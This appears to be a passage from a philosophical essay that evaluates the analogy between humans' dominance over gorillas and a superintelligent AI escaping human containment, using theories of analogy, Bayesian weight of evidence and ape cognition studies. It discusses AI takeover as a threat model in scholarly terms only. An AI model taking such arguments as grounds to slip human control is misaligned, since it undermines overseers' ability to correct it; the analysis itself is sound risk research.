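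A third response is to accept a rule with exceptions. Davies calls the statistical version of determination *uniformity*. For instance, nationality is a good guide to native language despite exceptions such as Switzerland, India and Canada. He also shows that the strength of such a rule depends on what one counts. Someone might know ten species of bird. In nine of them, every member of a species is the same colour. The tenth makes up 90 per cent of all birds, and two of its members match in colour only one time in five. A bird picked at random will then match another of its species only 28 per cent of the time. But the average match rate across the ten species is 92 per cent, which is the better guide to the colour of a species one is meeting for the first time.

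An AI and the people trying to contain it would be a new kind of pair, so the useful figure is an average across kinds of pair. Human control of other animals may count as only one kind, even though it covers many species.

Under Davies's definition, a factor is relevant to an outcome if it belongs to some set of factors that determines the outcome, and the set no longer determines it without that factor. The clearest sign of relevance is a pair of cases that differ in that factor and in outcome but match on everything else in the set. For example, cases in which the weaker party made or shaped the stronger one would help show whether it matters who built whom. The case of humans and gorillas can't show this because neither built the other.

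The comparison with children supports a deductive argument no better than the comparison with apes, though it differs from the AI case in other ways. In ordinary families, the more capable parents produce the less capable child, whereas with AI the less capable humans produce the more capable system. Most parents also want their children to do well, so their aims conflict less than the argument requires. Hinton's and Cotra's versions match the AI case more closely on starting resources, because the child is formally in charge. But they involve one child with no science or colleagues, while the AI case involves all of humanity.

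Many good analogies aren't deductive, so it would be unfair to reject either argument for that reason alone. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and it turned out to be an effective painkiller. He had no list of everything that determines what a drug does. Researchers who test drugs on animals don't have one either, and they test partly to catch reactions that no theory predicts. Davies himself accepts that nobody can write complete, exceptionless rules for complicated outcomes, and who controls whom is surely one of those. The rule is still useful because it turns a vague dispute about whether AI is "like" a human among gorillas into a list of factors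 that people can investigate one at a time.

### Norton's material theory

Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. On his *material theory*, an analogical inference gets its support from a *fact of analogy*, a particular fact true of both the source and the target.

His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon, published in 1610. Galileo watched through his telescope as sunlight advanced across the moon. Bright points appeared in the dark region ahead of it, grew, and joined the lit part. On Earth, sunlight reaches mountain peaks before it reaches the plains, so Galileo concluded that the bright points were peaks too. The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight cast the changing dark patterns on the moon as shadows, just as they cast shadows on Earth.

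Given that fact, the peak's height follows from geometry. A ray that grazes the moon at the edge of the lit region continues in a straight line to the peak. The ray meets the moon's radius at a right angle, so Pythagoras' theorem applies. If r is the radius and d is the distance along the ray to the peak, the peak's height is √(r² + d²) − r. Galileo calculated that the highest mountains were about four miles high, which is close to modern estimates.

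The uncertain step in this argument is accepting the fact of analogy, because something other than shadows might have produced the same patterns. Galileo suggested that a layer of dense material might surround the moon and affect the light, and he had to assume that this layer wasn't creating the bright points as a kind of mirage. The fact also supports only some conclusions. The moon's low, dark areas look like seas but contain no water, and a fact about shadows gave no reason to think they did.

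Norton points out that Galileo did not need the Earth for his analogy. He could have used a person's head turning towards a lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. If Norton is right about how analogies work, the ape argument doesn't need gorillas either. They illustrate some more general fact, and the argument is only as good as that fact. One candidate is that *when one party can predict a second party's moves much better than the second can predict the first's, the first eventually decides what happens to both*. This would have to be true of an AI and the people trying to contain it, and it is probably too simple because it leaves out, for instance, whether the better predictor can act on its predictions.

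The child argument suggests instead that *nobody can control workers whose work they can't judge*. This claim is more relevant because it is about supervision, which is what people would be trying to do. It is also easier to check, because many adults employ experts whose work they don't understand.

Norton thinks that people should check such facts by investigating them, as engineers do. The *Reynolds analogy* in engineering assumes that a fluid flowing through a pipe loses heat to the walls by the same process as it loses momentum to them. It is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers tested the analogy by measuring both, and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. An analogy between gorillas and AI might have similar limits. For example, it might hold for an AI that can act freely in the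 world but fail for one that can only answer questions.

### Bartha's objection and Norton's reply

Bartha agrees that Norton's account fits Galileo's analogy between the Earth and the moon. Galileo already knew how shadows work, so he had independent reason to accept the fact that connected the two. But Bartha objects that in many respectable analogies the connecting fact is the thing in doubt, and Norton's theory gives no guidance in those cases.

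The results about rectangles and boxes, for example, both follow from the fact that if several positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are all equal. With two numbers this gives the square, and with three it gives the cube. But a person who starts from rectangles and wonders about boxes doesn't need to know this fact, and someone who did know it could prove the result about cubes without thinking about rectangles. Bartha concludes that an analogy often leads to such a fact, but that the fact can't be what makes the analogy reasonable at the outset.

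He also describes an analogy that failed. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared the light given off by hydrogen, which comes only in certain colours, to the notes of a tuning fork or a vibrating string, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies, as there are in music. The comparison was wrong, and they had no independent evidence for it, but many people found it plausible enough to pursue.

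Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, answers that Bartha has mistaken his aim, which is to explain what makes an inference good. He accepts that an account like Bartha's could be useful for describing how scientists find good analogies. For an inference to be good, the fact of analogy must exist, but the scientist doesn't have to know it, just as people can reason validly without having studied logic. The colours of hydrogen turned out to have a quantum-mechanical origin quite unlike the vibrations of a string, so under Norton's theory the physicists' inference was a fallacy, and he accepts that result.

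Norton and Bartha largely answer different questions. Norton asks whether an inference had a real basis, which may become clear only much later, and Bartha asks whether a conclusion deserves investigation now. By Norton's standard, the ape argument either rests on a true fact or is a fallacy, and nobody yet knows which. People who have to decide whether to build a superintelligent AI can't wait to find out, so a standard like Bartha's is more practical for them, though it can't take them beyond the conclusion that containment might fail. Anyone who wants to go further has to state the fact that is supposed to connect the two cases and look for evidence that it is true, as Norton recommends. Much of that evidence can come from existing cases, including ones that involve neither apes nor children.

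## How far an analogy can move a probability

A fact about apes can support the gap hypothesis and still leave it improbable. Someone who puts the chance of containment failure at 50 per cent and then hears the ape argument needs to know whether to move to 51 per cent or to 90. Bartha's test doesn't show how far to move, because an argument either passes or fails it, and a pass is consistent with both figures.

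### Plausibility and probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "plausible". The first is fairly probable, which is a matter of degree. The second is *prima facie* plausible, which has no degrees and requires somewhat more than bare possibility. The conclusion of an argument that passes Bartha's test is plausible in this second sense.

In 1769 Joseph Priestley, a pioneer of chemistry and electricity, suggested that electrical force weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. His reason was that a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence inside it, just as a hollow shell of even density exerts no gravitational pull inside. Many other laws were consistent with what people then knew about electricity, and the analogy picked out this one as worth testing. But nobody could have worked out from the analogy whether the law had a probability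 of 0.2 or 0.7.

Improbable claims can deserve investigation, so a person can accept that the ape argument makes containment failure prima facie plausible and still expect containment to work.

Bayesians represent degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. According to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, analogies help show which hypotheses deserve a starting probability, or *prior*, high enough for later evidence to make them credible. Darwin described his own reasoning in much this way, though some scholars dispute that reading of him. In an 1860 letter, he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what people knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then asked whether natural selection explained many other facts. If the comparison with apes works like this, it shows that the gap hypothesis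 deserves consideration, but any strong case for the hypothesis has to come from elsewhere.

*Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) distinguishes two ways an analogy can support a conjecture. Incremental support raises a mathematician's confidence in the conjecture, and the paper gives a Bayesian account of it. The paper concludes that no formal account is likely to capture the other, non-incremental kind. Only incremental support can change a forecast, and this requires a measure of how strong the evidence is.

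### Two meanings of weight

The usual measure of how far evidence moves a probability is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. A probability of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.3 gives odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43.

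The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, defined the weight of a piece of evidence as the logarithm of this ratio:

W(H : E) = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so weights add up. Evidence for H has positive weight and evidence against it has negative weight. If E is equally probable whether or not H is true, its weight is zero.

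Good learned the method from Alan Turing, who used it to break German naval codes in the Second World War. They measured evidence in *decibans*, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One deciban is a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest difference in evidence that people can perceive. In his example, a die is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other number has a ratio of (2/3)/(5/6), or 4/5, and takes away 1 deciban, so three such throws roughly cancel one six.

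Evidence with a small positive average weight often points to the wrong answer. Turing proved that if the total weight in favour of a true hypothesis follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. Evidence with an average weight of 2 decibans therefore has nearly a one in three chance of pointing to the wrong answer. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, called Turing's result "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics".

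Keynes used "weight" differently, to mean the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. New evidence can lower a conclusion's probability, but it always adds to its weight in this sense. He compared two urns of black and white balls, one known to hold equal numbers of each colour and the other holding them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but more evidence supports that figure for the first.

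I. J. Good thought the amount of evidence behind a probability was "a crummy concept" and compared measuring it to weighing the documents that the evidence is printed on. He still suggested a measure, adding up the weights of the separate pieces of evidence and ignoring their signs. His dismissal seems too harsh for forecasts about AI. Two people may both put the probability of containment failure at 0.5, one after years of research and the other because she has no idea. As Keynes noted, the more people know about something, the less each new fact usually changes their opinion, so the novice should expect to revise her figure more.

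The two senses of weight are easy to confuse in discussions of apes. Primatologists have published so much that many statements about gorillas have a lot of weight in Keynes's sense, but as evidence for the gap hypothesis, this literature could still have close to zero weight in Good's sense.

### Evidence that everyone already has

There is a difficulty with treating the ape argument as evidence at all. According to Bayes' theorem:

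P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

If people are already certain of E, then P(E) and P(E | H) both equal 1, so P(H | E) equals P(H). Everyone who hears the ape argument already knows that humans dominate gorillas, so it seems that this fact can't change anyone's view of the gap hypothesis. This is a case of the *problem of old evidence*, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Bartha took it as a reason to think that analogical arguments can't confirm their conclusions.

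Some Bayesians reply that people may revise their priors after reflection, even when they have learned no new fact. This probably describes what happens when someone first hears the ape argument and finds it striking. But these Bayesians offer no rule for how large the revision should be. If they did, they would face Bas van Fraassen's objection that anyone who follows a fixed rule for raising confidence without new evidence will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

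*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) gives a more useful answer. It argues that Glymour considered one hypothesis by itself, whereas Bayesian analysis usually compares rivals. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it with general relativity. They could still compare how probable the oddity was under general relativity and under Newton's theory, and the comparison strongly favoured Einstein. Similarly, we can ask how probable human dominance over apes would have seemed to someone who didn't know the outcome, both if the gap hypothesis were true and if it were false.

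The same work warns that people who build a theory around a known fact may overestimate how probable the theory makes that fact. The gap hypothesis runs this risk because everyone who has proposed it already knew that humans dominate other apes, and because what counts as a "large enough" gap is easy to adjust afterwards.

### A hypothesis that links the two cases

A likelihood ratio of this kind only connects the apes with the gap hypothesis. Some philosophers of physics have dealt with a similar step from a source to a target, and their approach helps extend the argument to AI.

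In the 1970s Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off heat radiation, which is far too faint for astronomers to detect. William Unruh pointed out in 1981 that sound in certain moving fluids obeys equations of the same form as those Hawking used. Where the fluid flows inward faster than sound travels, sound can't get out. Physicists call this a "dumb hole". In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported observing the counterpart of Hawking's radiation in a dumb hole made from a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of very cold matter. Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg, in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argued that an observation like this could confirm that real black holes radiate.

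Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2018), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, turned the argument into a Bayesian model with four statements:

- **X:** The radiation doesn't depend on the fine detail of what a system consists of.
- **M:** Hawking's way of modelling black holes is accurate.
- **A:** The matching model of the laboratory fluid is accurate.
- **E:** Experimenters observe the radiation in the fluid.

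X makes both M and A more probable, and A makes E more probable. M and A are not directly linked. When experimenters observe E, the probability of A goes up, which raises the probability of X, which in turn raises the probability of M. Matching equations aren't enough without X, since two unrelated systems might obey similar equations by coincidence. In this model, people can learn about black holes from the experiment only if they are unsure whether X is true.

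In the ape argument, X could be the gap hypothesis. E would be the fact that humans came to dominate other apes, and M would be the claim that containment of a superintelligent AI fails. The argument doesn't need A, because people can see directly who dominates whom. Facts about gorillas then affect the probability of M only by making the gap hypothesis more or less probable.

Dardashti and colleagues intended their model for experiments, not for ordinary arguments from analogy. Experiments produce new evidence, so the problem of old evidence doesn't arise for them. The ape argument brings no new evidence and has to rely on comparing rivals instead. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, doubt that the two kinds of reasoning differ so much, and treat the fluid experiments as analogies of the sort Hesse described. Once one has estimated the likelihoods,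 the arithmetic for the ape argument is the same whoever is right about physics.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and their purpose is to show which ones matter.

Suppose someone gives the gap hypothesis a prior of 0.3. She thinks that containment would fail with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true. If it is false, she puts the figure at 0.4, since containment could fail for other reasons, such as carelessness. Her forecast of containment failure is therefore:

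0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

She now takes into account that humans came to dominate other apes. If the gap hypothesis is true, she gives this a probability of 0.9, not 1, because the gap between humans and other apes might not have been large enough. If the hypothesis is false, she gives it 0.6, because humans had other advantages that might have combined with intelligence to produce dominance. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. This raises her odds on the hypothesis from 0.43 to 0.64, a probability of 0.39, and her forecast rises to 0.60.

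A second fact is that humans and their ancestors were cleverer than other apes long before they dominated them. This counts against the gap hypothesis, although its defenders can say that the gap was still too small. Suppose that, given eventual dominance, such a long delay had a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.7 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.43, the probability of the gap hypothesis falls to 0.22, and the forecast falls to 0.51.

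| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the latest fact | Weight of the latest fact in decibans | Probability of the gap hypothesis | Forecast of containment failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Humans came to dominate other apes | 1.5 | +1.8 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| They also had a long early period without dominance | 0.43 | −3.7 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

After considering both facts, she is slightly less worried than when she started. The ape argument usually includes only human dominance, but with these numbers the early period is about twice as strong as evidence, and it points the other way.

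Suppose she changes only one number, deciding that human dominance would have been very surprising without the gap hypothesis, with a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.6. The likelihood ratio becomes 9, a weight of 9.5 decibans. Given this fact alone, the gap hypothesis has a probability of 0.79 and the forecast is 0.80. If she then adds the early period with the same figures as before, the forecast falls to 0.71, still well above where she began.

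The two versions differ only in how well she thinks *other* explanations predict what happened to the apes. People who debate the ape argument tend to focus on how well the gap hypothesis predicts human dominance, which is the 0.9 in the example. That number can't go much higher, but the number for the rival explanations could be almost anything, and it determines whether the ape comparison moves the forecast by 5 percentage points or by 25.

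The prior also matters a good deal. With a likelihood ratio of 9, someone who starts at 0.05 ends up at 0.32 and forecasts 0.56, compared with the first person's 0.80. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied how physicists handle this problem when they analyse gravitational waves, the ripples in space produced by events such as black hole collisions. In one collision, an early analysis with a standard prior ruled out zero for a measure of the black holes' combined spin. When researchers replaced that prior with one based on many other collisions, zero was possible again. Linnemann and Wüthrich found that physicists take a result that depends heavily on the prior as a reason to investigate further, however large the shift in probability. By that standard, a jump from 0.55 to 0.80 based on the comparison with apes would call for more study before anyone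 treated it as confirmation.

The example also simplifies the problem by grouping together every explanation on which the gap hypothesis is false. If humans owed their power to intelligence combined with large-scale cooperation, the gap hypothesis would be false, but a superintelligent AI whose copies worked well together might still escape human control. Human dominance would make this explanation more probable too, so the 0.4 in the example should rise. If humans instead owed their power to intelligence combined with something an AI would lack, the 0.4 should fall. A fuller model would give each explanation its own row, with separate predictions about apes and AI.

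### Why more species add little

Humans dominate chimpanzees, orangutans, elephants and whales as well as gorillas, but each species counts as a separate piece of evidence only if the cases are independent. If they were, and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. The probability of the gap hypothesis would rise from 0.30 to 0.76, and the forecast from 0.55 to 0.78.

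But the species aren't independent. Good gives the correct rule for two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2:

W(H : E1 and E2) = W(H : E1) + W(H : E2 | E1)

The last term is the weight of E2 for someone who already knows E1. Once we know that humans dominate gorillas, we learn little from the fact that they also dominate chimpanzees, because whatever gave them power over one, whether intelligence alone or intelligence along with something else, would very likely give them power over the other. Suppose dominance over each further species has a probability of 0.99 if the gap hypothesis is true and 0.97 if it is false. Each species adds less than a tenth of a deciban, and all four together move the forecast only from 0.60 to 0.61.

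In the extreme case, someone uses the same evidence twice, and the second use adds no weight. As Good points out, jurors shouldn't hold it against a defendant that he is in the dock. The reasons for putting him there overlap with the evidence they are about to hear, so they would count the overlapping evidence twice. Likewise, a person who hears the gorilla comparison from Russell, then a podcast, then a newspaper has one piece of evidence, plus some information about how popular the comparison is.

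Additional sources add much more when they differ in the right ways. For dumb holes, Dardashti and colleagues have in mind experiments on systems that obey different physical laws as well as consisting of different materials, such as fluids and light in special optical media. In their model, each new kind of system adds some confirmation, but the total approaches a ceiling. The forecast for the target can rise by at most:

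(1 − x) × (m₁ − m₀)

Here x is the prior of the shared hypothesis, and m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities of the target outcome if that hypothesis is true and if it is false. In the ape example, the limit is 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.4), or 0.35. Even endless varied and favourable cases could only raise the forecast from 0.55 to 0.90, because everyone would then be certain of the gap hypothesis and more animal cases would not change the forecast. With Dardashti and colleagues' values, three or four successful experiments are enough to get close to the limit if people already think the shared hypothesis more probable than not.

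For the gap hypothesis, the equivalent of a different physical system would be a pair in which the more able party isn't human, or one in which both parties are human. Dardashti and colleagues also prove that experimenters learn more about the target from a source they are less sure about beforehand. Pairs whose outcome is still unknown should therefore be more informative than another pairing of humans with a species everybody knows they dominate.

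### Analogies that an advocate has chosen

People who want to persuade others look for cases that support their conclusion. They can choose both the source of an analogy and which of its features to list.

Suppose a pessimist has looked at three unrelated pairs of unequal ability and tells us about one in which the more able party took control. Suppose each pair had a 0.9 chance of ending that way if the gap hypothesis is true, and a 0.6 chance if it is false. For a pair chosen at random, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5. But the pessimist needed only one suitable pair out of three. The chance of finding at least one is 0.999 if the hypothesis is true and 0.936 if it is false, a ratio of 1.07. The weight of evidence drops from 1.8 decibans to 0.3, and it would be lower still if the pessimist had looked at ten pairs. If the more able party had taken control in all three pairs and we heard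 about all of them, the ratio would be about 3.4.

Human dominance over gorillas is a fact, and it has the same likelihood ratio whoever brings it up, so one shouldn't ignore it just because pessimists mention it. The mistake is to treat it as typical of unequal pairs, or to update on it and leave out the cases the speaker didn't mention. The remedy is to decide which pairs count before looking at how they turned out, and then to include all of them. Optimists need to do the same when they cite pets that get their owners to feed them, or machines that people have always managed to switch off.

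How examples were selected matters much less when someone is trying to refute a rule that allows no exceptions. One counterexample would refute the gap hypothesis even if a critic had searched for years to find it. But to show that weaker parties *usually* keep control, the critic would need a fair sample, just as the pessimist does.

### When an analogy carries large weight

For a source whose outcome people can observe directly, the formula from the model of Dardashti and colleagues simplifies to:

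change in forecast = x(1 − x) × (m₁ − m₀) × (e₁ − e₀) / P(E)

The new terms e₁ and e₀ are the probabilities of the source's outcome if the shared hypothesis is true and if it is false, and P(E) is its overall probability. In the first version of the example, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.69, or about 0.05. The factors multiply, so a very small value for any one of them can make the whole change small. For an analogy to move a forecast a long way, several things have to be true:

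- People are unsure of the shared hypothesis beforehand.
- The hypothesis makes a large difference to what will happen in the target.
- The source's outcome was much more probable if the hypothesis is true than if the best rival explanations are.
- The source adds information that people didn't already have from similar cases.
- Nobody chose the source because of how it turned out.

Some analogies in science meet these standards very well. Geophysicists wanted to know how well iron conducts heat in the Earth's core, which nobody can visit. They squeezed iron samples between diamonds and heated them with lasers until the pressure and temperature matched those in planetary cores. The shared hypothesis is that iron has a particular conductivity under those conditions. Nobody knew the right value before the experiment, and a good experiment is far more likely to yield the hypothesized value if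 the hypothesis is correct than if it is badly wrong. Geophysicists also have strong independent reason to think that iron behaves the same way in a laboratory as in the core under the same conditions.

People arguing from apes to AI have nothing like that last piece of knowledge. Linnemann and Wüthrich argue that the more a result depends on the priors, the more confidence people need in them, which creates a dilemma for experiments on dumb holes. If the link between the fluid and the black hole rests on speculative theory, the experiment doesn't confirm much. If it rests on a well-tested theory of black holes, that theory already predicts the radiation and the experiment is unnecessary. The ape argument faces a version of the same dilemma, since people with a well-tested theory of who controls whom would have little need for a comparison with gorillas.

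The dilemma may be less severe for the comparison with apes, because there are more stages between knowing nothing and having a complete theory. Researchers can study many pairs of unequal ability, including pairs of AI systems, and gradually improve the estimates. The most important estimate in the example is the probability that humans would have come to dominate other apes if intelligence alone were not enough. It depends on what else humans had, which researchers can investigate without any theory of AI.

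## What gave humans power over other apes

The ape argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control what happens to gorillas.
2. Humans do so because they are more intelligent than gorillas.
3. A superintelligent AI would exceed humans in the same respect.
4. Therefore, such an AI would control what happens to humans.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a version of this argument that uses chimpanzees and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". The first premise needs little defence. Human control of other species has limits, but people could wipe out gorillas and have so far chosen to protect some of them. The third premise is true by definition if "the same respect" means general cognitive ability. But that phrase refers back to the second premise, so the AI must surpass humans in whatever gave humans their power.

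The argument works only if the second premise means something like the gap hypothesis, that greater intelligence was enough by itself to give humans control over gorillas. The premise could also mean only that humans would not have gained control without being more intelligent, which hardly anyone disputes but which is too weak to support the argument.

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean being good at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He excludes the ability to achieve objectives, so his version doesn't make the second premise true by definition. But he adds that these abilities gave humans power in the context of "the culture and technology we inherit and create". To find out how much that context contributed, psychologists have tested children too young to have absorbed much of it.

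### Children and apes on the same tests

Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains. According to the *general intelligence hypothesis*, a bigger brain improves every kind of thinking, so humans should outperform other apes by a similar margin on all mental tasks. According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, which appear early in childhood. On this view, children use these skills to absorb what their community already knows, and most other distinctively human abilities come from this learning.

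Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the two hypotheses against each other. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

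| Correct responses (%) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Remembering where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Combining quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning a solution by watching someone | 86 | 10 | 7 |
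| Working out what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Only some tasks allowed for lucky guesses, so the figures are best compared across a row, not down a column. The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. The largest difference was in learning by watching, where the children succeeded more than eight times as often as the chimpanzees.

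The tie on the physical tasks needs careful reading, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a toddler who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee will soon overtake it. The study doesn't show whether that is because of culture or because the child's brain is still growing. Children a year older might well have won on these tasks too. The uneven results are better evidence against the general intelligence hypothesis, which predicts a similar lead on physical and social tasks.

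Herrmann and colleagues also concede that there is another possible explanation. The children did better than the apes at several physical tasks that involved judging causes before acting, such as the one with the noise, so the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's intentions as a special case. If so, humans have a broader advantage in reasoning than the cultural hypothesis allows. The apes might also have been at a disadvantage because humans designed and ran the tests. But the apes had grown up around people and were bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects, so shyness probably doesn't explain the apes' low social scores.

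Later studies with the same battery make it harder to infer a species' power from its scores. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to get results much like those for apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to birds. Either apes are not much cleverer than monkeys and ravens in these respects, or the battery is too coarse to detect the difference. If it is too coarse, it might also have missed differences between apes and children.

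Chimpanzees may even be better than humans at some things. Magnus Vinding writes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that they have better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time while using it, and that they beat people at some video games that involve mazes. Psychologists dispute how to interpret such contests, because a laboratory chimpanzee may have practised a task for months before its human competitor first sees it. In Herrmann and colleagues' simpler memory task, there was no significant difference between the species. Even if chimpanzees do have better working memory, this wouldn't contradict the second premise, which doesn't require humans to lead in every ability.

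An educated adult is still far more able than any ape. But if people get much of their ability from what others teach them, the gap between humans and gorillas is partly a product of culture. The second premise therefore can't rest on the assumption that humans were intelligent first and then used their intelligence to gain everything else.

### Knowledge that outlives its owners

Other animals have culture too. Some birds learn their songs by imitation, and wild apes learn from one another how to crack nuts and fish for termites. Probably only humans have *cumulative culture*, in which each generation improves on the knowledge and techniques it inherits. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) credits the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd with the view that culture is common but cultural evolution is rare.

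Quintin Pope, who writes about AI, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in a species without cumulative culture, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information forward. A cleverer animal learns more in its lifetime, but its descendants have to start again. In another version of the essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that improvements in our ancestors' brains didn't matter much until culture let learning build up. After that, knowledge grew far faster than evolution could have added it.

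The best evidence comes from comparing people with equally good brains but different inherited knowledge. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected such cases in *The Secret of Our Success*, which a participant in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarizes. Most people alive today would soon die if they had to live as their distant ancestors did, unless hunter-gatherers taught them how. A number of European explorers died this way. There is no reason to think the explorers were less intelligent than the local people, so the difference must have been in what each group had learned. Davies's test for relevance requires this kind of comparison. Carlsmith likewise thinks a single human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

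Henrich also describes societies that lost complex technologies, such as boats, after they became isolated and their populations fell below a critical size. He argues that a small group has too few skilled people to learn from, so techniques disappear when their last good practitioners die. These cases are less clear than those of the explorers, because a group might also abandon boats it no longer needs. But if Henrich is right, human power depends on how many people are in contact with one another, and it can fall even when individuals remain as clever as before.

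The timeline of human history also suggests that intelligence wasn't enough. *Homo sapiens* appeared at least 200,000 years ago, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Some evidence suggests that farming then led people to evolve higher intelligence, a possibility that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* mentions without relying on it, but farming would still have come first. The writer David Chapman claims that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that culture produced the great increases in their power since then.

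Chapman's claim goes too far. The largest Australian marsupials, and most mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out long before cities or ploughs existed. In Australia and the Americas, many large animals disappeared after people arrived. Researchers still disagree about how much hunting and changes in the climate each contributed, but many think hunting was a factor. If so, small bands of people with stone-tipped weapons could destroy species much larger and stronger than themselves, which chimpanzees have never done. The period without dominance was therefore shorter than the dates for farming suggest, so it counts less against the gap hypothesis.

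But the extinctions don't show that raw intelligence was enough either. The hunters had inherited spears, fire and methods of tracking. Early humans probably already relied on culture for their food, since they had to learn from others how to cook and grind it. Destroying a species is also not quite the same as controlling it. The people who killed the last ground sloths probably didn't know they were the last. Gorillas lived on the same continent as humans throughout this period, but their survival came to depend on humans only much later, because of guns and the clearing of forests.

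### The capacity for culture

Defenders of the second premise can reply that cumulative culture requires a certain kind of mind, so culture isn't a rival explanation. Children are much better than apes at learning by watching, which is a cognitive ability. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run, but still treats the capacity for cumulative culture as arguably the most distinctive feature of human intelligence.

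This reply is largely right. If culture alone were enough, other animals that learn from one another should have built up technologies of their own. According to *Light Will be Thrown*, even social learning combined with creative invention would probably not be enough, so humans must have something else. Researchers haven't agreed on what it is, but it is probably at least partly mental.

Social learning and individual problem-solving may also evolve together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans with Bornean orangutans, which are more solitary in the wild. All the animals lived in zoos, so their surroundings were similar. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems and explored more cautiously. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this, because a species with more opportunities to learn from others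 gains more from a brain that is good at learning in general. The study compared only two species, which may differ in other ways, but its results are a reason not to separate intelligence from culture too sharply.

But the kind of social ability that psychologists test doesn't bring power by itself. Herrmann and colleagues point out that domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks, yet dogs live almost entirely under human control. Bodies matter as well. Elephants and killer whales pass on knowledge, but a killer whale can't light a fire or plant a field, however clever it is. Humans could do both because they had hands and lived on land.

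The second premise is therefore true if "more intelligent" includes the ability to learn from others and build on what they know, but much more doubtful if the phrase means only that each human is better at solving problems alone. An advocate who uses the broader meaning must also use it in the third premise. Evolution seems to have produced problem-solving and cultural learning together in humans, but an AI might have much more of one than of the other.

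### Leopards and mice

Human dominance is only one case of animals of different intelligence living together, and the post that opened *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* discusses others. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. The author, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no general tendency for the cleverest animal in an area to dominate the rest. Carlsmith likewise points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

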